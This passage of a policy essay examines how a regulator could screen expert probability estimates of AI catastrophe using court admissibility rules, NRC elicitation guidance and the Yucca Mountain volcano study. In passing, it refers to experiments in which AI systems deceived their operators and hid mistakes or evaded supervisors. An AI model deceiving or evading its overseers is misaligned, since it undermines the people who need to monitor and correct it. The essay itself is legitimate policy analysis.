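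Nobody can test the expert's 12% estimate before 2100, and even then a single outcome would reveal little about its accuracy. If humanity survives, the result will favour a rival who said 1% by a ratio of only 1.125 to 1, because the rival gave survival a 99% chance and she gave it 88%. If she claims that AI systems become better at hiding mistakes from their supervisors as they become more capable, researchers can test that now. She can therefore meet the testing factor for some of her premises but not for the final number.

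An expert who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 40% could submit her work for peer review. Reviewers could find a misreported experiment or a missing step in her reasoning, but they would struggle to tell whether the estimate should have been 15%. The U.S. Supreme Court treated publication as relevant to admitting expert evidence but not essential, since journals may not have published a sound idea that is very new or interests few people.

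The expert cannot supply an error rate, because that would require many similar forecasts with known outcomes, and there are none for human extinction. She could show how sensitive her estimate is to its inputs. If each of her three probabilities is ten percentage points too high, the corrected estimate is 6%, and if each is ten points too low, it is 21%. This range shows the effect of modest changes in her inputs, but it doesn't measure how often estimates like hers are wrong.

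There are also no recognised standards for how a lone expert should turn an argument about AI into a probability. She would do better on this point if she had given her numbers in a structured elicitation, which is a documented procedure for choosing experts, questioning them and recording their answers. An outsider could then check whether the organisers had followed the procedure.

A judge assessing general acceptance would ask whether the field accepts her method. Her 12% is close to the 10% median in the latest AI Impacts survey, but that is agreement with her conclusion. Engineers routinely multiply the probabilities of successive failures, usually with data on how often components fail. Using personal judgement for every factor is much more controversial, as Narayanan and Kapoor's objections show. Under *Frye* the result might depend on how the judge defined the field, because AI safety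 researchers may accept a practice that statisticians do not. Even wide acceptance might not help, because the Court warned in *Kumho Tire* that acceptance shows nothing when the discipline itself is unreliable, and gave astrology as an example.

Failing the error-rate factor would not by itself exclude an expert's testimony. Rule 702 does not mention error rates, and judges may set aside a factor that does not suit the expertise. But the expert would then need to show in some other way that her method is reliable. According to a 2000 committee note quoted in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to her conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and how she has applied it to the facts.

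*Joiner* is probably the harder obstacle. Suppose her 40% for loss of control rests on experiments in which present AI systems deceived their operators. Like the experts who reasoned from infant mice to an adult electrician, she would have to explain why the results carry over to very different systems, and also why they support 40% rather than, say, 10%, which would lower her total to 3%. With a tolerance limit of 5%, the decision could depend entirely on this figure, which her evidence does not determine.

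A careful judge would probably let her describe the experiments and the routes to catastrophe but exclude her 12% estimate. A regulator could do the same. Her account might help it design safety tests, but it would have no number from her to include in its risk range.

### Admissibility and weight

Admissibility is whether the jury may hear an expert's testimony, and weight is how much the jury believes it. Opponents can challenge the weight of admitted testimony through cross-examination and rival experts, which Justice Blackmun called the appropriate means of attacking "shaky but admissible evidence".

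Judges have often confused admissibility with weight. RumbergerKirk's *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702* criticises courts that treated every complaint about the basis of an opinion as a question of weight. The committee rejected that approach in its 2023 note. The judge must first find that the opinion has a sufficient basis. The jury then decides how much it matters that the expert has not read every study.

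A court that admits one expert can also admit others who disagree with her. The committee's note from 2000, reproduced in the U.S. Code (2023), allows for testimony based on competing methods in the same field. A judge could therefore admit one expert who estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe and another who estimates 12%, without deciding which is right. In that respect the rule suits a regulator that wants to keep a range of views.

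The courts' threshold for admitting evidence suits the worst-case rule much less well. A jury can give a barely admissible expert's testimony almost no weight. Under the worst-case rule with a 5% limit, however, the researcher's 12% estimate blocks the activity whether officials found her argument excellent or only just good enough. A regulator that used the courts' threshold with this rule would omit the weighing that makes a modest threshold safe. It would need either a stricter threshold or some way to give weak estimates less weight after admitting them.

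### Whether strict screening removes sound evidence

In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that judges who screen expert evidence will sometimes keep "authentic insights and innovations" from the jury, even if the screening is flexible. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the Court, thought this acceptable in a system designed to settle particular disputes. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, doubted that the rules required judges to become "amateur scientists".

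In a paper for a judicial forum, the law professor Michael Saks (2023) also asks how a judge without specialist knowledge can tell sound experts from unsound ones. He calls reliance on an expert's credibility "more of an illusion than a solution". Judges can ease the problem by appointing their own experts under Rule 706, but they must still decide whom to appoint.

Stevens, dissenting in part, raised a different objection in *Joiner*. Joiner's experts had claimed that the studies together supported their conclusion, even if no single study proved it. The trial judge examined the studies one at a time and found each inadequate. Stevens argued that it is not unscientific for experienced professionals to weigh all the available evidence, and noted that the Environmental Protection Agency assesses risks this way. His objection matters for AI because an argument for catastrophic risk usually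 combines experiments, theory and historical comparisons that would each fail alone. But combining weak evidence is legitimate only if the pieces are relevant and don't share the same flaw, so the expert would still have to explain how they support the conclusion together.

The Bendectin litigation is the strongest example of strict screening done well, but it gives little guidance on what to exclude when the evidence is thin on every side. Gross, in *Substance and Form in Scientific Evidence*, says that *Daubert*, the Bendectin case, is on its face "about as easy a case as the Supreme Court gets". Without a screen, eight confident experts might have persuaded a jury to disregard a large body of published research. Extinction estimates have no comparable body of research for an expert to contradict.

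The two camps also have partly different concerns. The 2023 committee worried about judges who failed to apply the rule, while Stevens worried about how judges applied it. A regulator could address both by requiring a reasoned decision on every estimate and assessing each argument as a whole.

### Canada's test

Canadian judges ask more openly whether expert evidence is worth hearing. In *R. v. Mohan* (1994), the Supreme Court of Canada required that the evidence be relevant and necessary, that no other rule exclude it, and that the expert be properly qualified. Canadian courts later added a second step, which the Supreme Court confirmed in *White Burgess v. Abbott and Haliburton* (2015). The judge weighs the benefit of the evidence against its possible harm, such as taking up time or impressing jurors more than it should. If the science is novel, judges also consider questions much like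 those in *Daubert*.

*White Burgess* also made impartiality part of the threshold for admitting expert evidence. Shareholders suing their company's former auditors relied on an accountant from another firm, where a different office had uncovered the alleged errors. The court let her testify. It held that judges should exclude an expert who is unable or unwilling to give fair, objective and non-partisan evidence, but that an employment connection does not normally prove this. American judges usually let the jury weigh an expert's bias.

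Under the Canadian approach, neither a job at an AI company nor a job at an organisation that campaigns for a ban would by itself disqualify a researcher's estimate. The second step of that approach may be more useful to a regulator than the rule on impartiality, because it gives officials an explicit reason to consider how much harm wrongly admitting an estimate would do under their decision rule. Rule 702 does not include this consideration.

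### Evidence from AI systems and the judges' science manual

In the United States, Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it may not cover a party that offers a program's output without an expert. The advisory committee proposed a new Rule 707 that would apply the same reliability conditions to that output, and published a draft for comment in August 2025. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department opposed the draft and argued that existing rules are adequate.

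On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, but to revise the draft and keep studying it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that the earliest any version could take effect was more than three years away. At a meeting in Boston on 15 October, invited specialists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary output of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Ontario is going ahead with its own rules on AI-generated evidence and faked recordings. Their text was due in November, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

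The revised American draft is still a useful guide for a regulator that receives probabilities of catastrophe from language models, such as the 241 that answered the AI Impacts question. Under the text Furman sets out, the party offering AI output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced it reliably. In exceptional cases other proof could suffice, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The committee wanted judges to consider whether those tests took place in circumstances similar enough to the case at hand. The language models' estimates would very probably fail this standard, because nobody can run such a test for human extinction and a model's short explanation of its answer does not establish that the process behind the answer is reliable.

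Judges learn about scientific method partly from the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies produce. Its fourth edition, released in 2025, was the first to have a chapter on climate science. On 29 January 2026 a group of Republican state attorneys general demanded that the Center withdraw the chapter, and on 6 February its director confirmed that it had done so (Bloomberg Government, *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash*, 2026). The National Academies kept the chapter online for some months.

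In June, a forensic accountant argued in National Law Review's *The Reference Manual Fails Its Own Test* (2026) that the chapter would fail the standards the manual teaches. The Academies later removed the chapter too, after criticism from President Trump and other Republicans (Scientific American, *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual*). They said they were reviewing how the chapter came about and were not questioning the validity of climate science (Eos, *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges*).

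The removal did not change Rule 702, so climate scientists can still testify under it, but judges have lost a common starting point for assessing their testimony. A regulator that published an official guide to AI risk could expect similar pressure from whichever side disliked it, and there is far less agreement about AI catastrophe than about climate change.

### Where the comparison with a regulator fails

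The families in *Daubert* had to prove that Bendectin had probably caused injuries that had already happened. When the case returned to the appeals court, the judges required evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects. To see why, suppose a drug raises the number of affected children from 100 to 150. Only 50 of the 150 cases are due to the drug, so the drug is probably not the cause of any one child's injury. A study showing this increase would not win the child's case, but a drug regulator would want to know about it immediately.

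An estimated 12% chance of extinction from AI falls far short of the "more likely than not" standard (above 50%) that decides most civil cases, but it is more than twice a tolerance limit of 5%. Officials should therefore judge whether an estimate is relevant by comparing it with their own limit rather than the civil standard.

Excluding evidence also has different consequences for courts and regulators. A judge who excludes every expert on one side can still reach a verdict, because the party with the burden of proof loses. When the families' claim failed, the court had no further decision to make about the drug. A regulator that excludes every estimate of AI risk must still allow or forbid the activity, and either choice affects the public. The same admission criteria can favour opposite sides under different statutes, because the default outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.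 Excluding a company's low estimates blocks its system if the company must prove safety, while excluding the high estimates lets the system through if the agency must prove danger.

Rule 702 also relies on opposing parties. Each side chooses experts who help its case and pays lawyers to challenge the other side's experts, so it makes sense that whoever offers testimony has the burden of showing that it is admissible. If a regulator collects estimates itself, no party offers them, so no one has that burden. If it relies on submissions instead, companies can usually afford to commission a well-documented low estimate, while a critic with a sound argument may not have the money to document it as well. A regulator can correct for this by asking an expert to fill a gap in her reasoning or by paying for the missing study, which a judge can seldom do.

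Blackmun also argued for strictness because courts, unlike scientists, cannot keep revising their conclusions and must settle disputes "finally and quickly". A regulator can admit an estimate for a year and review it when new experiments appear, so it has less reason to exclude evidence that is merely incomplete. American agencies already apply a looser standard than Rule 702. But a regulator cannot postpone every decision until the evidence improves, because a company may release a system in the meantime and be unable to take it back.

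## How agencies screen expert evidence

Rule 702 binds federal courts but not US agencies. In a formal hearing, the Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency receive any oral or documentary evidence, and requires it to exclude only what is irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious. The agency's decision must rest on "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence". Agencies make most general rules without a formal hearing. Officials publish a proposal, read the public comments and explain their final choice, and nobody rules on whether an expert's evidence is admissible.

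*Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) shows how much looser the substantial-evidence standard is than *Daubert*. Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, applied for disability benefits, and an expert testified that the economy had 240,000 bench assembly jobs and 120,000 sorting jobs he could do. She relied partly on her own surveys of employers, which she refused to hand over because they contained confidential client information. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that her refusal did not automatically prevent her testimony from being substantial evidence. A trial judge applying Rule 702 might well have excluded it.

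Judges control agencies mainly by reviewing their decisions afterwards. They ask whether a decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". To pass this test under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. An AI regulator could therefore read the researcher's 12% estimate without first deciding whether it meets the *Daubert* factors. But the regulator would have to explain its reasons if the estimate decided the outcome or if it disregarded the estimate.

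### Cautious assumptions and predictions at the edge of science

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia, but most of the evidence came from workers exposed to far more than ten parts per million. The agency reasoned that nobody had shown any level of a carcinogen to be safe, so it should set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

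The Supreme Court struck the new limit down in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that the agency first had to show that the existing exposure more likely than not posed a significant risk, though it did not have to calculate an exact probability. For example, he wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour significant.

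Stevens also allowed agencies to use cautious assumptions to interpret their data where the science is incomplete, even at the risk of protecting people too much, if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supports those assumptions. He rejected the benzene limit because the agency had relied on a general assumption about carcinogens instead of a finding about benzene at ten parts per million.

An AI regulator could apply the same distinction to the researcher's 40% estimate for loss of control, which is based on the assumption that more capable systems will behave like those in the deception experiments. If a reputable group of specialists shares that assumption and gives its reasons, the regulator could adopt it as a cautious reading of the experiments, but it could not assume that every AI system is dangerous until someone proves otherwise.

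The "more likely than not" standard in the Benzene case applies to the existence of a significant risk, so the agency did not have to show that any particular worker would probably die. Similarly, a regulator with a 5% tolerance limit would need to find that the risk of catastrophe probably exceeds 5%, not that catastrophe is probable. The case has limited authority beyond its facts because Justice Stevens was interpreting one workplace safety statute and no opinion had a majority. Congress could set a lower or higher threshold for AI.

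*Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) concerned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) optimistic assumption that nuclear waste sealed in a permanent repository would release nothing into the environment. The NRC had to account for the environmental effects of nuclear waste when it licensed power plants. No such repository existed, and an appeals court found the assumption arbitrary.

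The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be at its most deferential. She also noted that the NRC had openly discussed the uncertainty and had balanced the zero-release assumption with pessimistic ones elsewhere in the same table, such as that all the volatile material in the fuel would escape before the repository closed.

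Judicial deference protects an agency's optimistic predictions as well as its cautious ones. A court might uphold an AI regulator's well-explained choice to adopt only low estimates, even if another regulator could just as reasonably have adopted high ones. The regulator's own criteria matter more as a result, because a judge is unlikely to correct a poor selection that is competently explained.

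Courts still defer to agencies on scientific questions despite recent changes in the law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, but it left deferential review of their factual findings in place. The Court relied on *Baltimore Gas* again in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a dispute over the environmental review of a Utah railway. A judge would now decide independently whether a statute allows an AI regulator to use the worst-case rule, but the regulator would still have wide discretion to decide which estimates are credible.

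### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five conditions

The NRC has written down how it expects an applicant to choose experts. In the 1990s the Department of Energy was studying Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for a repository that would have to contain nuclear waste for thousands of years. No experiment could run that long, so the department planned to rely partly on expert judgement. *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996) sets out a procedure that NRC staff would accept. Nuclear specialists usually call it NUREG-1563.

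Kotra and colleagues set five conditions for the specialists whose judgements the department collects:

| Condition | What the staff suggest looking at |
|---|---|
| The experts have the necessary knowledge | Education, professional experience, publications, recognition by peers |
| They have shown that they can apply it | Research or consulting on related problems, earlier elicitations, reviews of others' work |
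| They represent a broad diversity of independent opinion and approaches | Where they trained, their experience and their scholarly approach |
| They are willing to have their names published with their judgements | Their agreement to be identified |
| They are willing to disclose all potential conflicts of interest | A written statement in the public record |

Diversity is a property of the whole panel, so a regulator can judge whether an estimate meets that condition only by looking at the others. If four admitted estimates come from researchers with the same training and methods, a fifth from the same group adds little diversity, however good it is. A regulator that uses this condition should therefore choose all its experts at once, because an expert's chances could depend on when she applied if estimates are accepted one at a time.

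The NRC's commissioners were especially interested in the condition that experts be willing to be named. *Staff Requirements* (Hoyle, 1995), written by the agency's secretary after a staff briefing in June 1995, records that they considered this willingness "an important criterion". They also wanted to know who would decide who counts as an expert, and how. For a major study of reactor accidents in the 1980s, the NRC had let experts remain anonymous if they wished. In a later joint project with the European Commission, the organisers expected their 16 experts to let their names be linked to their probabilities and reasons if, for example, an independent review required it.

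For AI estimates, this condition would exclude any survey that publishes answers without names, because no outsider can ask an anonymous respondent to defend her figure. It might also exclude people with valuable inside knowledge, such as an employee of an AI company who thinks the risk is high but fears for her job. A regulator could interview such a person in confidence and then ask someone willing to be named to examine her argument and give an estimate. The public could question the named expert, though not the original source.

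Kotra and colleagues are more lenient about conflicts of interest. They recommend experts with fewer conflicts where practicable but do not assume that a conflict will distort someone's judgement. Nuclear waste was a small field, and in some disciplines nearly every specialist had worked for one of the interested parties. They therefore wanted a panel whose members' interests balanced each other, with every conflict documented. The same approach would suit AI, where many experts on the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them.

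### Expert judgement and obtainable data

Kotra and colleagues suggest considering a formal expert elicitation when data are not reasonably obtainable, when uncertainties are large and matter to the decision, when more than one model of the problem fits the data, or when someone must judge whether a simplifying assumption is cautious enough. AI catastrophe meets the first three conditions.

Agencies do not accept expert elicitation as a substitute for data that an applicant could reasonably obtain. In 1989, NRC staff criticised the Department of Energy for planning to rely too heavily on expert opinion in place of measurements and analysis, and worried that it might use elicitation as an excuse to avoid gathering more data. An AI company could be tempted to do the same. If researchers can test whether a system evades its supervisors, a panel's opinion that it probably does not should carry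 little weight until someone has run the test.

The NRC does not have to accept the result of a sound procedure. Kotra and colleagues write that following all nine of their recommended steps "in no way guarantees" that the judgements will satisfy the applicant's burden of proof. At a hearing, the licensing board would have wide discretion over how much weight to give the experts, and the staff could not predict whether it would give them any. A badly flawed or poorly documented procedure, however, would count against the applicant. An AI regulator should therefore treat meeting the procedural criteria as necessary but not sufficient for an estimate to enter the admissible range.

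Under the procedure, the applicant should also re-examine the elicitation if new information appears that could alter the experts' opinions, and update it where appropriate. This would be demanding in AI, where new systems appear every few months, so a regulator would need to specify in advance which kinds of findings call for a new elicitation.

### Outlying experts in earthquake studies

Two large studies in the 1980s showed how much the handling of experts can affect a result. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated earthquake risk at 69 reactor sites in the eastern United States, and the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds, did the same for 56 of them. Both used expert interpretations of essentially the same data, but their results differed significantly. According to Kotra and colleagues, a later review attributed the difference mainly to how each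 study combined its experts' answers. The NRC adds that experts within each study also disagreed widely.

Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, recall that such disagreements had led to disputes over how much shaking engineers should design for at a given site. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the industry's institute asked the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to propose a better procedure. The committee published its proposal as *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). A review for the National Academies noted that the report dealt mainly with eliciting and combining expert opinion, and much less with calculating the hazard.

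The committee distinguished four meanings of consensus. The experts might all accept the same value for an uncertain quantity, or all hold the same probability distribution for it. They might instead agree that a combined distribution represents the views of their group, or those of the scientific community as a whole. The committee thought the first two kinds were hard to achieve and often misleading, because experts may give in to social pressure or fatigue. It aimed for the fourth kind, in which experts can keep disagreeing about earthquakes as long as they agree on how opinion in their field is distributed.

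In November 2024 the NRC extended this approach to other subjects with its *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (NUREG-2255). The guidance's stated objective is to represent the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views, meaning where opinion is concentrated, how most of it is distributed and how far it extends. Polling whoever replies or relying on the most eminent specialist does not achieve this.

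The procedure separates four roles. Resource experts present data without giving an opinion on the question. Proponent experts make the judgements and defend them against challenges from the others. Technical integrators combine the judgements into one distribution. Independent reviewers follow the project from the start so they can point out problems while there is still time to correct them.

Suppose one proponent gives a far higher probability than the others. They all question one another's evidence and assumptions. She may revise her figure, but nobody should press her to agree. If the gap remains, the integrators document the reasons for it, keep her individual judgement in the record and check how much it changes the final result. They may also carry her view into the later analysis separately, as an extreme case.

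Organisers can still leave out an expert's answers if she misunderstood the question. In a project on human error at nuclear plants, the organisers asked how likely a given condition was to lead to a failure. Several experts thought they were being asked how often the condition occurs. One continued to misunderstand after repeated explanations, and the lead integrator left that person's answers out. Experts could easily make a similar mistake with AI, if one estimates the chance of extinction *given* superhuman AI while the rest estimate the overall chance. A regulator could leave out that estimate because it answers a different question, regardless of how high it is.

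The difficult part of the procedure is deciding how much of the community an outlying expert represents. In the earlier example, nine experts estimated 1% and one estimated 20%. If a tenth of the field shares the outlying expert's view, it gets a weight of 10% and the average is 2.9%. If only one specialist in a hundred shares it, a faithful weight would be 1% and the average would be about 1.2%.

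The worst-case rule ignores this difference. A regulator could instead compare its limit with a high percentile of the distribution, such as the 95th, which is the value with 95% of the weight at or below it. If the tenth expert has a weight of 10%, the 95th percentile is 20%, and the activity fails under a 5% limit. If the weight is 1%, the 95th percentile is 1%, and the activity passes. This rule prevents one eccentric expert from blocking every activity, but it can also lead the regulator to disregard a specialist who is right before her colleagues are.

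| Share of the field that holds the 20% view | Average | 95th percentile | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 20% | 20% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 1% | 20% |

Small panels make this problem worse. The NRC found in three trial projects that workshops became less effective and harder to manage with more than about six or seven proponents. If one specialist in 20 holds a certain view and the organisers pick six at random, the chance that at least one holds it is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If they invite someone because she holds it, the view gets a sixth of the panel, more than three times its share of the field. A regulator can therefore use a small panel to learn the arguments on each side, but needs other evidence, such as a survey, to estimate how common each view is.

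The default in the 2024 guidance is to weight experts equally when the panel is balanced. The guidance leaves open whether integrators should use unequal weights when a panel is unbalanced or an expert has ignored part of the evidence, and it warns that weighting without a clear rationale can introduce bias. Integrators could base the weights on how well experts answer questions with known answers, as the statistician Roger Cooke proposed.

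The 2024 guidance is stricter about conflicts of interest than Kotra and colleagues. Employees of companies that hold or seek a licence, and people who receive substantial support from those companies, should not serve as experts unless their knowledge is unique in the field. An AI regulator that adopted this rule would have to decide how often to use the exception. Staff at AI companies may be the only people who have studied an unreleased system closely, but that does not give them unique knowledge of how a society would respond to a catastrophe. They could serve as resource experts on the system while others estimate the probability of catastrophe.

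### The chance of a volcano at Yucca Mountain

The best test of these ideas against a regulatory threshold took place at Yucca Mountain. The region has several small volcanoes, and the youngest, Lathrop Wells, erupted about 80,000 years ago. Molten rock rising through the repository could damage the waste containers and carry radioactive material to the surface. The Department of Energy needed to know how likely this was, but geologists had published conflicting estimates.

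In 1995 and 1996 the department's contractor, Geomatrix Consultants, put the question to ten earth scientists. They attended workshops, visited the area and gave their assessments in individual interviews. In simplified form, each expert had to estimate:

annual probability = (new volcanic events per year in the region) × (chance that one of them reaches the repository)

For example, three events per million years, each with a 0.5% chance of hitting the repository, would give a probability of 1.5 in 100 million per year. The real models were more complicated because the experts disagreed about what counts as a single event and where future events were likely to occur. Most experts considered several models and assigned a probability to each.

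Geomatrix combined the ten assessments with equal weights. The mean was 1.5 in 100 million per year (1.5 × 10⁻⁸), with a 90% interval from 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 4.9 × 10⁻⁸, a roughly 90-fold range. Most of the uncertainty came from the experts' doubts about their own assessments rather than from their disagreements with one another.

Under the standard that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued for Yucca Mountain in 2001, the department could leave an event out of its safety analysis if the event had less than one chance in 10,000 of happening in 10,000 years. That is one in 100 million per year. The experts' interval lay on both sides of this cut-off:

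| Result of the elicitation | Annual probability | Compared with the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 90% interval | 0.054 in 100 million | About one-eighteenth |
| Mean | 1.5 in 100 million | 1.5 times |
| Top of the 90% interval | 4.9 in 100 million | 4.9 times |

The department used the mean, so it had to include volcanoes in its analysis. Using the median could have led to the opposite result. If the distribution was roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the median was about 0.5 in 100 million, half the cut-off. The mean was higher because a few large values raise a mean much more than a median. A regulator that chooses between the mean and the median after seeing the estimates could therefore choose the outcome.

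The NRC's staff did not treat the elicitation as final. In 2000 the department agreed to show them what would follow if the annual probability were one in ten million, nearly seven times the experts' mean, and to examine new magnetic surveys for signs of buried volcanoes. After further surveys and drilling, the department convened a second panel of eight experts, some of them new, whose 2008 estimates roughly doubled the mean to about three in 100 million. This was still above the cut-off, so volcanoes stayed in the analysis.

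The NRC lists this elicitation among the uses of expert judgement in the licence application that the department submitted in 2008. The government abandoned the project soon afterwards, and no licensing board ever ruled on how much weight to give the experts.

A regulator should be careful about applying this example to AI, because the volcanic cut-off only determined whether the department had to study an event further. Once volcanoes were in the analysis, the department multiplied the harm they might cause by their probability and compared the total radiation dose with a legal limit. Admitting a high estimate therefore led to more analysis, whereas under the worst-case rule it would lead to a ban. An AI regulator could also use two steps. It could require a company to investigate a danger if a single credible estimate exceeded a low threshold, but stop the activity only on the basis of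 a better-supported estimate.

The volcanologists also had far more data than AI forecasters do. They could date old lava, map where it had erupted and count past events, though there were few. Their careful procedure still left an uncertainty of nearly two orders of magnitude. The same procedure is unlikely to produce a narrow range for AI catastrophe, but it would show which assumptions make the range wide.

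### Public data as a condition

An agency can also screen evidence by asking whether outsiders can check it. In January 2021 the EPA issued a rule that required officials to give more weight to certain studies if their underlying data were available for independent validation. The rule covered studies that measured how harm changes with exposure to a pollutant and that supported the agency's most important regulations. The agency's head could exempt individual studies. The first draft, from 2018, would have required the data to be public.

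The rule's supporters argued that people who must pay for costly regulations should be able to check the science behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar demand of forecasters. Critics of the rule replied that it would weaken some of the best evidence on public health, because researchers often promise to keep their subjects' medical records confidential.

Their main example was the Six Cities study of 1993, in which Harvard researchers followed more than 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjustment for smoking and other risks, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. The study influenced American limits on fine particles in the air, but the researchers could not publish the participants' records. They instead opened the data to an independent team from the Health Effects Institute, whose thorough reanalysis confirmed the main findings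 in 2000 without making the data public.

The EPA's rule lasted less than four weeks. The agency had put it into effect immediately, relying on a statute that lets agencies manage their internal affairs. On 27 January 2021, Judge Brian Morris of the federal court in Montana ruled that it was a substantive rule, so the EPA could not skip the usual waiting period. The new administration then conceded that the statute did not authorise substantive rules and asked him to cancel the rule, which he did on 1 February. He therefore did not have to decide whether it is reasonable to require a study's data to be public before relying on the study.

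An AI regulator faces the same conflict when an estimate depends on a company's confidential tests. Requiring public data would exclude both a warning from someone who has seen dangerous behaviour in an unreleased system and a company's reassurance based on secret results. Under the worst-case rule, only excluding the warning could change the outcome. The arrangement for the Six Cities study is a better model because it lets independent experts examine confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. The regulator should still require the estimator's reasoning to be public, since an argument rarely contains private records.

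President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, on 23 May 2025. It lists nine qualities that federal science should have, including reproducibility, transparency, openness about error and uncertainty, falsifiable hypotheses, unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, with exceptions for matters such as privacy. The White House science office issued guidance in June 2025, and in August agencies began publishing their plans for carrying out the order.

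Few scientists object to the listed qualities, but thousands signed an open letter against the order. Their main concern was enforcement, because each agency head chooses a senior appointee to oversee complaints that staff have broken the rules, so a political official could overrule a scientific judgement in the name of good science. The administration replies that agencies had used poor or exaggerated science and that the order would restore public trust.

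One provision of the order, which bears directly on the worst-case rule, says agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions and scenarios only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise relevant to the decision. The order's example is a climate scenario that assumes more coal use by 2100 than some estimates of recoverable coal. Officials can compare that assumption with evidence about coal reserves, but experts disagree about whether AI catastrophe is highly unlikely. An official who excluded a 12% estimate because catastrophe is highly unlikely would be assuming an answer to the question the experts were asked.

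The order's requirements for reproducible and falsifiable work have the same limit as the testing factor in *Daubert*. An estimator can meet them for her experiments and models but not for her final number, so a regulator should ask her to state which steps rest on judgement.

On the same day, Trump signed another order telling the NRC to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk, in proportion to the dose. He gave the agency until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. The Benzene case permits cautious assumptions of this kind, and reputable scientists have long supported this one, although others dispute it. But a president can still press an agency to drop an assumption that the courts allow. An AI regulator's important criteria would be more likely to survive a change of government if they were written into its statute.

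## Checking the question, the reasoning and the model behind an estimate

The organisers of the nuclear human-error project left out one expert's answers because the expert kept answering a different question. A regulator that collects published estimates of AI catastrophe will meet this problem more often, because few of the estimators had the regulator's question in mind. It should therefore check which question each estimate answers before it examines the reasoning.

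### Matching the event, the date and the policy

Some mismatched estimates are still usable as bounds. Extinction by 2070 would also count as extinction by 2100, so nobody can consistently give the earlier date a higher probability. Likewise, an event that kills everyone also kills more than 60% of people, so the first outcome cannot be more probable than the second.

Suppose a regulator's limit is a 5% chance that AI kills more than 60% of people by 2100. An expert who gives extinction from AI by 2070 a 7% chance must give the regulator's event at least 7%, so her estimate counts against the activity even though it is for a different event. An estimate of 1% would not count in the activity's favour, because she might think a less complete disaster, or a later one, is much more likely. A low estimate is reassuring only if it covers an event at least as broad as the regulator's and a period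 at least as long.

This shortcut fails when neither event includes the other. If an estimate of existential catastrophe also counts AI takeovers that leave people alive, the regulator would have to ask how much of the figure comes from those takeovers.

The assumed policy is harder to correct for, because forecasters often leave it unstated. An overall forecast mixes two probabilities:

*p* = *s* × *p*(with regulation) + (1 − *s*) × *p*(without regulation)

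Suppose a forecaster's overall estimate of catastrophe is 4%, she thinks governments are 60% likely to regulate, and she expects regulation to halve the risk. Her estimate is then 4% / 0.7, or about 5.7%, without regulation and about 2.9% with it. Her published 4% falls below a 5% limit only because it includes the chance that governments will regulate. An agency should ask her for a separate probability under each decision it might take.

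### One group of forecasters, several questions

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, show how much the choice of question can matter. In April and May 2023, they followed up the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), who had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 participants were "concerned" AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom they expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Because they chose people who disagreed, the results do not indicate how common either view is.

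The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, sceptical and concerned participants read background material, debated online and held regular video calls with members of the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

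| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
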